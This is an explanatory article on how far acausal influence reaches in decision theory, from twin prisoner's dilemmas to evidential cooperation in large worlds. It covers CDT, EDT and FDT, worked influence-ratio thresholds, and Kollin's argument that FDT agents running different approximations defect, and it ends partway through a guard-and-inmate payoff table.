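# How far acausal influence reaches: only close copies, or also agents with different values

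## What acausal influence is and why its reach is disputed

Acausal influence is an idea from decision theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how an agent ought to choose. It is the amount by which your choosing an act raises the probability that another agent does the matching act, with no causal link between you. The two agents exchange no signals and may never learn of each other's existence, but they decide in a similar way, so each one's decision is evidence about the other's.

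Philosophers disagree about whether such a connection is ever a reason to act. Those who accept it as a reason disagree about how far it reaches. Some limit it to exact or very close copies of yourself, while others extend it to distant strangers who want quite different things. The question gained practical consequences when Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed cooperating on this basis with the inhabitants of other parts of the universe.

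### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The twin prisoner's dilemma is this game played once against a copy or near copy of yourself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the payoffs at $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. You and your twin are in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that you both reason the same way from the same considerations.

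Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose an act based on what it causes. Your act has no effect in the other room, so a CDT agent assigns some probability q to the twin cooperating and holds q fixed while comparing the options. Cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000, while defecting is worth q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of q. The CDT agent therefore defects, the twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

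Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news, counting everything it is evidence for. An EDT agent does not hold q fixed. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the agent compares these two sums:

- cooperating: p(C₂ | C₁) × R + p(D₂ | C₁) × S
- defecting: p(C₂ | D₁) × T + p(D₂ | D₁) × P

Here p(C₂ | C₁) is the probability that player two cooperates given that player one does, and the other terms follow the same pattern. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, T the lone defector's payoff and S the lone cooperator's. Against an exact copy, the mixed outcomes have probability zero, so the EDT agent expects $1,000,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting, and it cooperates.

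Acausal influence can be measured in the same notation as p(C₂ | C₁) − p(C₂ | D₁), the difference your choice makes to the probability that the other player cooperates. It is 1 if the other player is an exact copy of you and 0 if your choice tells you nothing about theirs. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, define the term this way and add that influence applies to particular decisions, not to agents as a whole. You might have a lot of influence over someone's move in a prisoner's dilemma and none over what they eat afterwards. Other authors use "correlation", "entanglement" or "logical influence" for much the same thing, though the meanings are not identical.

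Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Soares, who introduced it, compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but you can't coherently imagine them giving different answers to the same sum. An FDT agent thinks of its choice in the same way. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it reasons that if it cooperates, the copy will too. Both cooperating is better for it than both defecting, so it cooperates.

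EDT and FDT agree about the twin but disagree about the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard account, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, though some refined versions of EDT avoid this result. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision. So under FDT, a statistical association with another agent is not enough for acausal influence, and the other agent has to run your decision procedure or something that tracks it.

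Neither theory requires a perfect match. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes an opponent who makes the same choice as you 80% of the time. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, cooperating against that opponent yields $800,000 on average and defecting yields $201,000, so cooperating is still far better when the influence is 0.6 instead of 1. In the same paper, however, the FDT agent defects against an opponent who runs CDT.

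Most philosophers who favour CDT reject the whole premise. They can grant that the twins will choose alike, but they deny that this gives either twin a reason to cooperate, since neither can change what the other does. The argument parallels an older one about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected you to leave behind a second box holding $1,000. Under CDT, you should take both boxes. Oesterheld cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers in which about 30% of professional philosophers took both boxes and about 20% took only the closed one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that each side has committed defenders.

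CDT does support cooperating with copies in one case. Suppose you learn today that someone will copy you tonight and enter you and the copies in a dilemma tomorrow. A CDT agent would commit now to cooperating, because a commitment made before the copying causes what the copies will do. But as Oesterheld points out, this covers only agents who descend from your future self. It doesn't cover agents who already exist or who arose elsewhere, and the dispute about reach is about those agents.

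### From a copy to a stranger

Oesterheld's donation game, adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, shows what changes as the players resemble each other less. Twenty people receive the same letter and reply with C or D, without communicating with each other. Replying with C earns every other player $2, while replying with D earns the sender $5. The players care only about their own bank balances, and the organiser tells them in the letter that they were picked because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

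If everyone cooperates, each player collects 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone defects, each gets $5. A lone defector among 19 cooperators would get $43, and a lone cooperator among defectors would get nothing. Defecting pays more than cooperating whatever the others do, so the causal argument for defecting is the same as before. But if the other 19 are exact copies of you in exactly the same circumstances, and they decide deterministically, a mixed result is impossible, and your deliberation settles whether you get $38 or $5.

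Hofstadter calls cooperating on these grounds superrationality. His argument in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) does not mention copies. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States who divide 507 by 13 will both write down 39, without any "sympathetic magic", because arithmetic is the same in both places. Likewise, if reasoning determines an answer to the dilemma, every rational player will reach the same one, and each can then ask which outcome is better if everyone chooses alike. Each player must also rely on the others to see this and to rely on the others in turn. (When Hofstadter posed the dilemma to 20 friends in a real letter, 14 defected.) Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar decision procedures instead of shared rationality, because in real life nobody certifies that everyone is rational. The choice of argument affects how far the influence reaches. If it depends on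 correct reasoning, it should extend to every agent that reasons correctly, but if it depends on similarity, it may not extend to agents whose decision procedures are too different.

Small differences from an exact copy seem to matter little. Oesterheld imagines near copies who have forgotten a childhood memory, or play basketball better, or read the letter in Arial where you read it in Times New Roman. Chi and Aldred begin with a near copy who gets shoes of a different colour just before deciding. These differences shouldn't affect anyone's reasoning about the game, so you can still be highly confident, though not certain, that the near copy will do what you do.

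From there Chi and Aldred consider agents who are less and less like you: a near copy made a day ago who has since lived in slightly different surroundings, one made a year ago, an identical twin with a somewhat different upbringing, a random human, a random biological being (including aliens), and a random intelligent being, biological or artificial. They expect influence to weaken along the way because the differences become more important. The list does not show how fast influence weakens or which differences weaken it. A year of separate life changes many things at once. The copy may face the choice in a different situation, or in a different mood that makes one of you worry more than the other about being exploited. A stranger may share none of your history but endorse the same decision theory. Some agents who endorse it will have other values, such as Chi and Aldred's example of an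 agent that wants as many paperclips as possible.

### The fragile view and the broad view

Chi and Aldred compare the two main positions in an appendix to their explainer. On the fragile view, even small differences between you and another agent sharply reduce your influence. It is already much weaker over agents who accept the same decision theory as you but face a slightly different situation, or are in a mood that tilts their reasoning, than it is over exact copies. Someone who holds this view can cooperate with an exact copy and still expect to have almost no influence over a stranger who has read the same books on decision theory.

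On the broad view, sharing a general way of deciding is enough for significant influence, even between agents with different values. For example, two agents who both follow EDT would have significant influence over each other even if one of them wants paperclips. Differences of situation need not matter much, because both agents can be said to face the same abstract choice of whether to adopt a policy of cooperating with others who reason like this. Both camps agree that influence does not extend to agents who do not reason this way. Oesterheld, who leans towards the broad view, gives the example of a donation game against 19 people who you know make fun of superrationality, where cooperating in the hope of influencing them would be pointless.

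Oesterheld does not claim that the influence is strong. He writes that even if he received such a letter himself, he would not think of his own decision as determining the others' with anything near certainty. But he doubts that the influence vanishes between agents who are not close copies. Current conceptions of decision theories are compatible with a very large set of possible minds, since an agent can use EDT with all kinds of goals and methods for assigning probabilities. So agents with different values can share a decision theory. This does not yet show that sharing one makes their choices correlate, and a defender of the fragile view will want an argument for that.

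Nobody can currently settle the question by calculation. FDT clearly applies to two runs of the same procedure, but it has no agreed rule for when two different procedures count as the same one. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), applying FDT would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. EDT requires only conditional probabilities, but reasonable people can assign very different ones to the choice of an alien they have never met. Oesterheld suspects that no simple general principle describes how the decisions of different agents in different situations correlate, and he calls his position scepticism about the fragile view, not a refutation of it.

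### Why the reach matters

On Earth the question seldom matters much, because people usually know a good deal about one another from past behaviour and ordinary psychology, and their own choices add little to that evidence. Oesterheld therefore applies superrationality to a universe so large that most of it lies beyond any possible contact. Chi and Aldred give three ways in which physics could make the universe that large: space may be infinite or at least far larger than the part we can observe; eternal inflation makes our universe one bubble among many; and the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics implies a vast and growing number of parallel branches. Any one of these would be enough for there to be very many agents. A large but finite universe might not contain enough, since estimates of how often intelligent life arises vary widely, and Chi and Aldred disagree with each other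 about that case.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) combines the two ideas: you benefit the values of similar reasoners far away because doing so makes it more likely that they benefit yours. Oesterheld, who introduced it as "multiverse-wide superrationality", illustrates it with someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. This person can add 1 more unit of value by their own standard, or do something worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who also value happiness, art and science. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world already rich in interesting things but full of misery that she could easily relieve. If each helps the other's cause, both gain by their own standards. Neither will ever find out whether the other helped, so the first agent can rely only on their own decision as evidence about the second's.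 The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that did some of the work on ECL, no longer treats it as a priority, according to CLR's *Overview*.

It would be natural to think that ECL could make do with close copies, since a large enough universe contains plenty of those too. The trouble is that copies have little to offer each other. In the donation game even exact copies have something to trade, because each wants money in a different bank account. ECL concerns people who care about what happens in the world at large. If you want less suffering everywhere, so does your copy, and your copy is already working on it without any encouragement from you. Chi and Aldred draw the consequence that if all the agents you influence had exactly your values, you should act just as you would if they did not exist. (The case they set aside is an action that helps your shared values only because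 those agents exist.)

Many parallel Everett branches, for example, would contain people very like us. We might have a lot of influence over them, but their default behaviour already suits us. The agents who could benefit us most by changing their behaviour are those who would otherwise pursue different goals, and their decisions resemble ours least. Chi and Aldred suggest that misaligned superintelligent AI may be an extreme case, with great power to benefit us but hardly any susceptibility to our influence.

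If the fragile view is right, most of the reason for ECL disappears, but the reason to cooperate with a twin remains. The broad view preserves the reason for ECL but does not guarantee that cooperating benefits your values overall, because when you cooperate, agents who share your values also become likelier to spend resources on other people's goals. Your influence over those agents could be much greater than your influence over agents with different values, since whatever shapes an agent's values may also shape how it decides. This worry usually accompanies the fragile view. Whether ECL recommends cooperation therefore depends on the influence ratio, which is your average influence on agents who share your values divided by your average influence on agents who do not. Chi and Aldred call the ratio's size highly contested and take no joint position on it, though Chi personally thinks that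 our influence on agents with other values is strong enough for ECL to recommend cooperation.

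## How much influence cooperation needs

The influence ratio compares two averages, so it helps to be exact about what they measure. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, one of a series of posts on ECL from 2023, defines the influence of an agent A on an agent B as

d(B | A) = p(B does x′ | A does x) − p(B does x′ | A does y)

Here x and y are two acts open to A, x′ is B's counterpart to x, and p stands for A's beliefs. In a prisoner's dilemma, x and x′ are cooperation and y is defection, so the difference is again p(C₂ | C₁) − p(C₂ | D₁).

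Being likely to match someone is different from having influence over them. Suppose you think Bob has a 90% chance of cooperating whether you cooperate or defect. If you cooperate, he will probably match you, but your influence is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If you instead think he has a 55% chance of cooperating when you cooperate and a 45% chance when you defect, he is less likely to match you if you cooperate, but your influence is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

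Influence is defined for a particular choice, so Finnveden speaks of A's influence on B in general only when each of A's acts clearly corresponds to one of B's and the difference in probabilities is the same for every pair. A assigns these probabilities, so B's influence on A may differ.

Finnveden also sets aside cases where B predicts what A will do, or learns something about it, and responds to that. The only remaining source of influence is A's belief that the two of them may be following similar algorithms.

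### Two players

Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Paying costs Alice $1 for certain and raises the amount she expects from Bob by d × $3, where d is her influence on him. As an EDT agent, she should therefore pay if d is more than 1/3. If d is 0.5, she expects to end up with $0.50 more by paying than by not paying. In any game of this form, an EDT agent should cooperate only if its influence exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it gets when the other player cooperates.

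When the benefit is large compared with the cost, very little influence is enough. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, worked this out for the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares later used, where each prisoner can take or decline $1,000 and receives $1,000,000 only if the other declines. Lewis averages two of the agent's probabilities that both will choose alike, one given that he takes the money and one given that he declines it. On the evidential calculation, declining is better if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the cost divided by the benefit. Here r = 0.001, so the average has to exceed 0.5005. If d is the influence, the average equals (1 + d)/2, so the condition is d > r, and an influence of just over 0.001 is enough.

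Lewis concluded that even a poor replica of you, such as an ordinary fellow prisoner, might be reliable enough to raise the problem. (He did not think you should cooperate. For Lewis the figure marks the point at which two conceptions of rationality start to disagree, and on his own conception you should take the thousand however alike the prisoners are.)

When you cooperate in either of these games, only you give something up. In ECL, you also have to count what agents who share your values give up.

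### A model with a million agents

Chi and Aldred illustrate this with a toy model of 1,000,000 agents. Of these, 10,000 (1%), including you, have exactly the same values, such as wanting a utopia. The other 990,000 have values that you are neutral about, such as wanting paperclips. Every agent faces the same two options:

- Defect: produce $1 worth of whatever the agent itself values.
- Cooperate: produce $3 worth of value and spread it evenly over the values of all the agents.

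Since 1% of the agents share your values, $0.03 of each cooperator's $3 goes to your values. Chi and Aldred assume that your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same by 0.002 if that agent shares your values and by 0.001 if not.

If you defect, your values gain about $21:

- $1 that you produce yourself
- 9,999 × 0.002 × $1 ≈ $20 from agents who share your values

The other agents also become likelier to defect, but what they then produce is worth nothing to you. If you cooperate, your values gain about $30:

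- $0.03 from your own $3
- 9,999 × 0.002 × $0.03 ≈ $0.60 from agents who share your values
- 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03 = $29.70 from agents with other values

So you should cooperate. In expectation, your choice influences about 20 agents who share your values and 990 who don't. When one of the 20 cooperates, your values gain $0.03 instead of $1, a loss of $0.97. Your own cooperation loses another $0.97. Each of the 990 adds only $0.03 by cooperating, but together they outweigh these losses by about $9.

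### The threshold for the influence ratio

The influence ratio in this example is 2. Chi and Aldred refer to a critical ratio at which cooperation stops being worthwhile. They give no formula for it, but one follows from their assumptions.

Let g be the gain factor, meaning the value a cooperator produces for every $1 it could have produced for itself (3 in the example). Let f be the share of agents who have your values (0.01), N the number of agents, s your influence on those who share your values, and o your influence on the others. If N is large, what you produce yourself is negligible, and your choice is worth approximately:

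- defecting: N × f × s
- cooperating: N × f × s × gf + N × (1 − f) × o × gf

Write R for the influence ratio s/o. Dividing the value of cooperating by the value of defecting gives gf + g(1 − f)/R. Cooperating is better if this is more than 1, which (as long as gf is less than 1) means that

R < g(1 − f) / (1 − gf)

With Chi and Aldred's numbers, the threshold is 2.97/0.97, or about 3.06. The table uses their gain factor and 1% share and varies only the influence ratio.

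| Influence ratio | Value of cooperating ÷ value of defecting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3.06 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.33 |

A ratio of 2 makes cooperating about 1.5 times as good as defecting, and a ratio of 10 makes it about a third as good. (The totals of $30 and $21 give slightly less than 1.5 because, with only a million agents, the $1 you could produce yourself is not negligible.) These figures count only what your choice adds, not what the other agents would have done anyway. Including that would bring the two values closer together but not change which is larger.

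When few agents share your values, the threshold is close to the gain factor g, so as a rule of thumb, cooperation is worthwhile if g is larger than the influence ratio. Someone who thinks the ratio is 10 should cooperate when each $1 given up produces more than about $9.20 for everyone, but not when it produces $3.

The size of the gain factor depends on the available opportunities. Chi and Aldred expect large gains for much the same reasons that humans benefit from trade, including comparative advantage and diminishing returns to pursuing a single goal. But the $3 has to be worth $3 to the recipients, and an agent that misjudges what they value will waste part of it. Chi and Aldred expect agents to be fairly good at judging what others value, though humans today can make only broad guesses about alien values, for instance that most agents who think about ECL would rather have more resources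 than fewer.

The same threshold comes out of a model in which values can overlap by degrees. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, compares benefiting your own values by x units with benefiting those of a randomly chosen civilisation by 1 unit. Here f is the average overlap between your values and another civilisation's, and the averages in the influence ratio are weighted by overlap. You should favour your own values only if

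x > f + (1 − f)/R

Setting x = 1/g turns this into the condition above. On the right-hand side, f is how much you care about the random civilisation's values apart from ECL, and (1 − f)/R is the extra reason to help that ECL supplies. Leaving out civilisations run by misaligned AI, Finnveden guesses that f is about 0.18 and R about 3, which makes the right-hand side about 0.45. You should then help a random civilisation only if you can do at least 2.2 times as much for it as for yourself, compared with 5.6 times without ECL. Finnveden calls these inputs terrible and puts little weight on them.

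### Why weak influence can be enough

In a large population, an influence as weak as 0.001 doesn't favour defecting, though Chi and Aldred say that many people at first think it does. The threshold depends only on the ratio of s to o, so halving both changes nothing. You would bring fewer agents with other values round to helping you, but you would also draw fewer agents who share your values away from their own work, so the gain and the loss from cooperating would both be halved.

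Your own contribution is the exception, because your influence over yourself is always 1. In a small population, this can reverse the answer. If both influences in the million-agent model are ten times weaker, defecting is worth $3.00 and cooperating $3.06. If they are a hundred times weaker, defecting is worth $1.20 and cooperating $0.33. If the population is then also 100 times larger, with the same shares, defecting is again worth about $21 and cooperating about $30.

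A footnote in Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* suggests handling both cases at once by including yourself in your average influence on the agents who share your values. In the million-agent model with influences a hundred times weaker, that average becomes 0.00012, against 0.00001 for the other agents. The ratio is then 12, well over the threshold of 3.06. The same method covers the game between Alice and Bob. Alice is the only agent who cares about her bank balance, so her average influence on agents who share her values is 1 and her influence ratio is 1/d. Requiring d × $3 to exceed $1 is the same as requiring this ratio to be below 3.

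The main example in *Asymmetric ECL* shows how a large world can make possible a deal that two agents on their own would refuse. Alice wants paperclips but lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples and lives where staples and paperclips both cost $6. So Alice can make 6 staples for every paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make only 1 paperclip for every staple he gives up. Each agent has an influence of 0.1 on the other.

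If Alice and Bob are the only two agents, no deal works. Alice's choice raises the probability that Bob helps by only 0.1, so she gains by giving up one paperclip only if he would make more than 10 in return. With the same influence, Bob gains from a deal for 6 staples only if he gives up fewer than 0.6 of his own.

Now suppose there are huge and equal numbers of agents in Alice's position and in Bob's, and that each has an influence of 0.2 on agents of its own kind and 0.1 on agents of the other kind. Every paperclip-wanter can give up one paperclip to make 6 staples, and every staple-wanter can give up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips. For each pair of agents, one of each kind, Alice's choice to cooperate gains 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 paperclips and loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Bob's gains 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 staples and loses 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, so both benefit. The influence between the two kinds is as weak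 as before, but where Alice earlier faced the certain loss of one paperclip, she now faces a 0.2 chance of losing one for each of many agents like her.

The two groups don't have to be the same size, since the terms can be more generous to the larger one. Finnveden finds that some deal is possible whenever the product of the two sides' influence ratios is less than the product of the benefits each can provide to the other per unit it gives up. In the example, the first product is 2 × 2 = 4 and the second is 6 × 1 = 6, so a deal is possible.

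Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the problem as bargaining between many players who are unsure of each other's values. Here too, what a player produces in its own universe becomes negligible when there are enough players. You benefit from a compromise if you expect to gain more from the cooperation of players with other values than you lose from players with your own values also compromising.

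### Limits of the model

Chi and Aldred stress that their numbers are only illustrative and that setting up the model differently gives somewhat different conclusions. One example is the effect of f, the share of agents with your values. In their model, cooperation becomes easier to justify as f grows. The threshold is 3.06 when f is 1% and 6 when it is 20%. Once f reaches a third, cooperating is the better choice even for someone who ignores acausal influence, since a third of $3 is $1. Chi and Aldred think this is realistic in some situations and not in others. The model also leaves out that you can probably provide more value to others when their values are more diverse. In some models that include this, cooperating becomes less attractive as f grows.

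The assumption that everyone faces the same decision is also less innocent than it looks. If all 990,000 of the other agents wanted paperclips, $2.97 of every cooperator's $3 would go to paperclips, and they would cooperate without any regard to you. Your choice would then tell you little about theirs. The model makes more sense if the others are divided into 99 groups of 10,000. An earlier draft of the explainer, by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, has a note to this effect: every agent is in your situation if all value systems are equally common and neutral towards one another. (Nguyen is Chi's surname.)

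Very small groups cause the opposite problem. An agent whose values nobody else shares can secure $1 for them by defecting. If it has an influence of 0.001 on everyone else, cooperating would gain it only about $0.003, because a millionth of each $3 goes to its values. It should therefore defect. You don't share its reason for defecting, so your cooperation is poor evidence that it will cooperate. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that their model misses this, because it assumes your influence is the same whatever situation the other agent is in.

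Real agents can also choose how much to cooperate. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types of player divide their resources between their own goals and the other type's, with diminishing returns to each. Treutlein varies the probability that a player assigns to others being of the other type, and argues that this probability can also account for doubts about whether players are similar enough to cooperate. As the probability falls, the gains from trade shrink, roughly with its square if returns follow a square root and more slowly if they are logarithmic. A small amount of cooperation may therefore still be worthwhile when influence on agents with different values is low, though the gain would be small.

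The threshold treats the gain factor and the influence ratio as separate numbers, but they are linked if, as Chi and Aldred suggest, you have the least influence on the most powerful agents. The case for cooperating depends on the product of the two. Suppose one kind of agent could do $3 worth of good for your values and another kind $30 worth. If your influence is 0.001 on the weaker kind and 0.00005 on the stronger, each weak agent adds $0.003 to the expected value of cooperating and each strong one adds $0.0015. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the gain factor for superintelligent AIs with the influence ratio for people much like yourself.

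The size of the influence ratio is contested, and none of these models determines it. Finnveden guessed 3 but admits to feeling "pretty clueless" about it. At that ratio, cooperating and defecting would be almost equally good in the million-agent model. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) suggests it is plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, the ratio could easily exceed the threshold, and most opportunities to cooperate would not be worth taking.

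## Whether influence requires the same decision procedure or only a similar one

The thresholds for the influence ratio are based on conditional probabilities, so they measure influence as an EDT agent would. An FDT agent instead asks what would change if its decision procedure gave a different output. The two methods give the same answer for exact copies, but can give completely different answers for agents that are only similar. How far acausal influence reaches therefore depends partly on which decision theory you use.

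### What depends on your choice under FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT with a graph in which each node is a variable and arrows run from a variable to whatever depends on it. One node stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure. To evaluate cooperating, the agent sets that node to "cooperate", deletes any arrows leading into it, and recalculates only the variables downstream. A CDT agent does the same with the node for its physical act. An EDT agent deletes no arrows and updates every variable that correlates with the act.

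Under FDT, your choice influences another agent's choice only if a path of arrows leads from your procedure's output to theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that such a path exists when two systems compute the same function, and that if a predictor has a flawed model of you, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". They compare this to two calculators. A cosmic ray might disturb either one, but each is still a good guide to the other's answer. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe an FDT agent who cooperates because her twin runs her algorithm or a close approximation of it. They think a procedure and a decent approximation of it should still vary together, but concede that nobody has a full theory of similarity between procedures.

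A calculator that malfunctions because of a cosmic ray is still built to compute the same sum as a working one. FDT's implications are less clear when two agents compute different functions that usually give the same answer. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that agents normally differ in this way and that FDT agents would then defect.

### Agents who approximate the same theory

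No real agent can carry out all the calculations FDT calls for, so Kollin assumes agents approximate them. They might estimate expected values from random samples, or use rules of thumb for plans too complicated to work out. Two agents will probably approximate differently. Kollin thinks of a decision procedure as a very large table that lists an act for every situation, so procedures that differ in even one entry are distinct and get separate nodes.

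In the usual graph for twins, the top node stands for FDT's output, and an arrow leads from it to each player's act. Setting that node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate. In Kollin's graph, the top node stands for what ideal FDT would recommend. Arrows lead from it to your approximation and your opponent's, and from each approximation to that player's act. You don't run ideal FDT, so the node you set is your own approximation. Setting it deletes the arrow from the ideal, which leaves no path to your opponent. Your choice therefore doesn't change your opponent's probability of cooperating, so defecting is worth more, as it is for a CDT agent. Your opponent reasons the same way, so you both defect.

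An agent who uses conditional probabilities gets a different answer from the same graph. If your approximation outputs "cooperate", that is evidence that the ideal recommends cooperating, and therefore that your opponent's approximation outputs it too. Kollin therefore prefers a version of FDT that treats the procedure's output as evidence instead of intervening on it. This version is unfinished. Yudkowsky and Soares mention it in a footnote and point out that nobody has defined conditional probabilities for false statements about what a function outputs. Kollin also admits to being unsure what causation and correlation mean between logical statements. Roughly, one statement causes another if you would prove it first and use it to prove the other, and two statements correlate if learning one is evidence about the other.

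An FDT agent could reply that the opponent might happen to use exactly the same approximation. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, a probability of just over 0.001 would be enough. Kollin answers that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, so even a small probability is too optimistic. That seems right for strangers, but for two installations of the same program the probability could easily exceed 0.001.

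Kollin compares FDT with an attempt to get cooperation under CDT by declaring that a perfect physical copy of you is you, so that your act is also the copy's act. Few people would count this in CDT's favour, because cooperation would end if the two rooms differed slightly in colour. FDT ignores many such physical details, which makes cooperation somewhat more likely, but Kollin thinks FDT has the same weakness.

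### An illustration with numbers

Kollin gives no figures but does assume that the two approximations are independent of each other, given the ideal recommendation. That is enough for a simple illustration. Suppose you think the ideal is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and each agent independently departs from it with probability e. If you cooperate, your opponent cooperates with probability (1 − e)² + e², because either both of you followed the ideal or both of you departed from it. If you defect, your opponent cooperates with probability 2e(1 − e). Your influence is the difference:

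(1 − e)² + e² − 2e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)²

| Probability of departing from the ideal (e) | Opponent cooperates if you cooperate | Opponent cooperates if you defect | Influence under EDT | Influence under exact-procedure FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Influence declines gradually under EDT but disappears entirely under a version of FDT that requires exactly the same procedure. In Alice and Bob's game, where the threshold is 1/3, EDT agents should cooperate as long as e is below about 0.21. With Lewis's threshold of 0.001, they should cooperate even if e is as high as 0.48. If the agents have different error rates e₁ and e₂, the influence is (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), so an agent who errs 1% of the time has an influence of about 0.2 on one who errs 40% of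 the time.

These figures depend on your being unsure what the ideal recommends. If you are already 90% confident that it recommends cooperating, your influence at e = 0.1 is about 0.39 instead of 0.64. If you are certain, it is zero, because your own choice then reveals only whether you made an error. (DiGiovanni suggests that perhaps only logical identities survive conditioning on what you know, which would bring EDT much closer to exact-procedure FDT.)

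Correlation also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Kollin notes that agents with little intelligence or computing power may fail to take correlation into account. Working out every correlation takes a lot of computation, and in most situations an agent that considers only the causal effects of its acts will do nearly what EDT recommends. A limited agent trying to follow EDT may therefore behave like a CDT agent.

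### Objections to Kollin's argument

Kollin credits Oesterheld with suggesting that agents might follow ideal FDT exactly in some situations and approximate it in the rest. If two agents both follow the ideal in a set of simple situations, such as a textbook prisoner's dilemma, they share a node for those situations and can cooperate in them. Kollin replies that the two sets would have to be identical, since with one extra situation in either set the agents would no longer share a node. An agent with more computing power would probably follow the ideal in more situations, and the decisions that matter most are rarely simple. Giving each situation its own node would remove the need for identical sets, but Kollin doubts there is a single obvious way to divide the world into situations, especially if they vary continuously.

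Agents might also settle on the same natural way to approximate the theory without communicating. Kollin finds this plausible but thinks it mainly helps agents who use conditional probabilities. For them, any convergence raises the correlation, while agents who rely on logical causation need a perfect match. An agent with plenty of computing power would also have to give up accuracy to match a weaker one.

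Some agents may not start with an ideal decision theory. Two developers might each give an AI system a few basic principles and let it approach an ideal theory gradually as it grows more capable. Small differences in the principles, or accidents along the way, could make the correlation between the two systems much lower. Kollin accepts that agents who use conditional probabilities might then fail to cooperate, but he sees no advantage for standard FDT, since it would be even less clear that one system's procedure determines the other's output. For ECL this may be the most important objection, because distant civilisations have not copied their decision theories from a common source.

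Kollin credits Finnveden with proposing that you should imagine yourself running the ideal theory, since you know that your opponent's approximation depends on it. Kollin thinks this would backfire if both agents did it. Each would expect the other to cooperate because the other imagines facing an ideal agent, and would defect, believing the other won't anticipate it.

The argument still leaves FDT with some influence over agents who are not exact copies. If your opponent's procedure is a noisy model of yours in particular, an arrow leads from your node to theirs. This may be true of a predictor who studies you closely, but it isn't true of an alien who happens to reason much as you do.

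### Whether FDT can use correlation instead

Kollin's remedy is a problem for anyone who preferred FDT to EDT. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a philosophy blogger, argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that treating your procedure's output as evidence turns FDT into a form of EDT and brings back the smoking lesion problem, because you should expect to have the lesion if your procedure outputs "smoke". Counting only correlations with other procedures would exclude the lesion itself, but not a procedure that checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity between procedures that is not just the correlation between their outputs, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks none exists.

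Kollin finds the smoking lesion unpersuasive as an objection to EDT. One defence is that a smoker who notices an urge to smoke has already learned whatever smoking would reveal about the lesion, so an EDT agent can smoke. Where this defence fails, Kollin doubts that the smoker is really making a choice. If this reply works, using conditional probabilities has little downside. Otherwise, we have to choose between the lesion problem and an influence that may disappear when two agents differ even slightly.

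### The same procedure with different observations

In Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, the node that an agent sets is FDT's output for that agent's beliefs about the world, graph and observations. Two agents can therefore set different nodes even if both follow FDT perfectly. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between a deterministic agent and its clone. One, picked at random, learns that it is the guard, and the other learns that it is the inmate. The guard gets 1 more than the inmate would in the same position. In the table, the inmate's payoff comes first.

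| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

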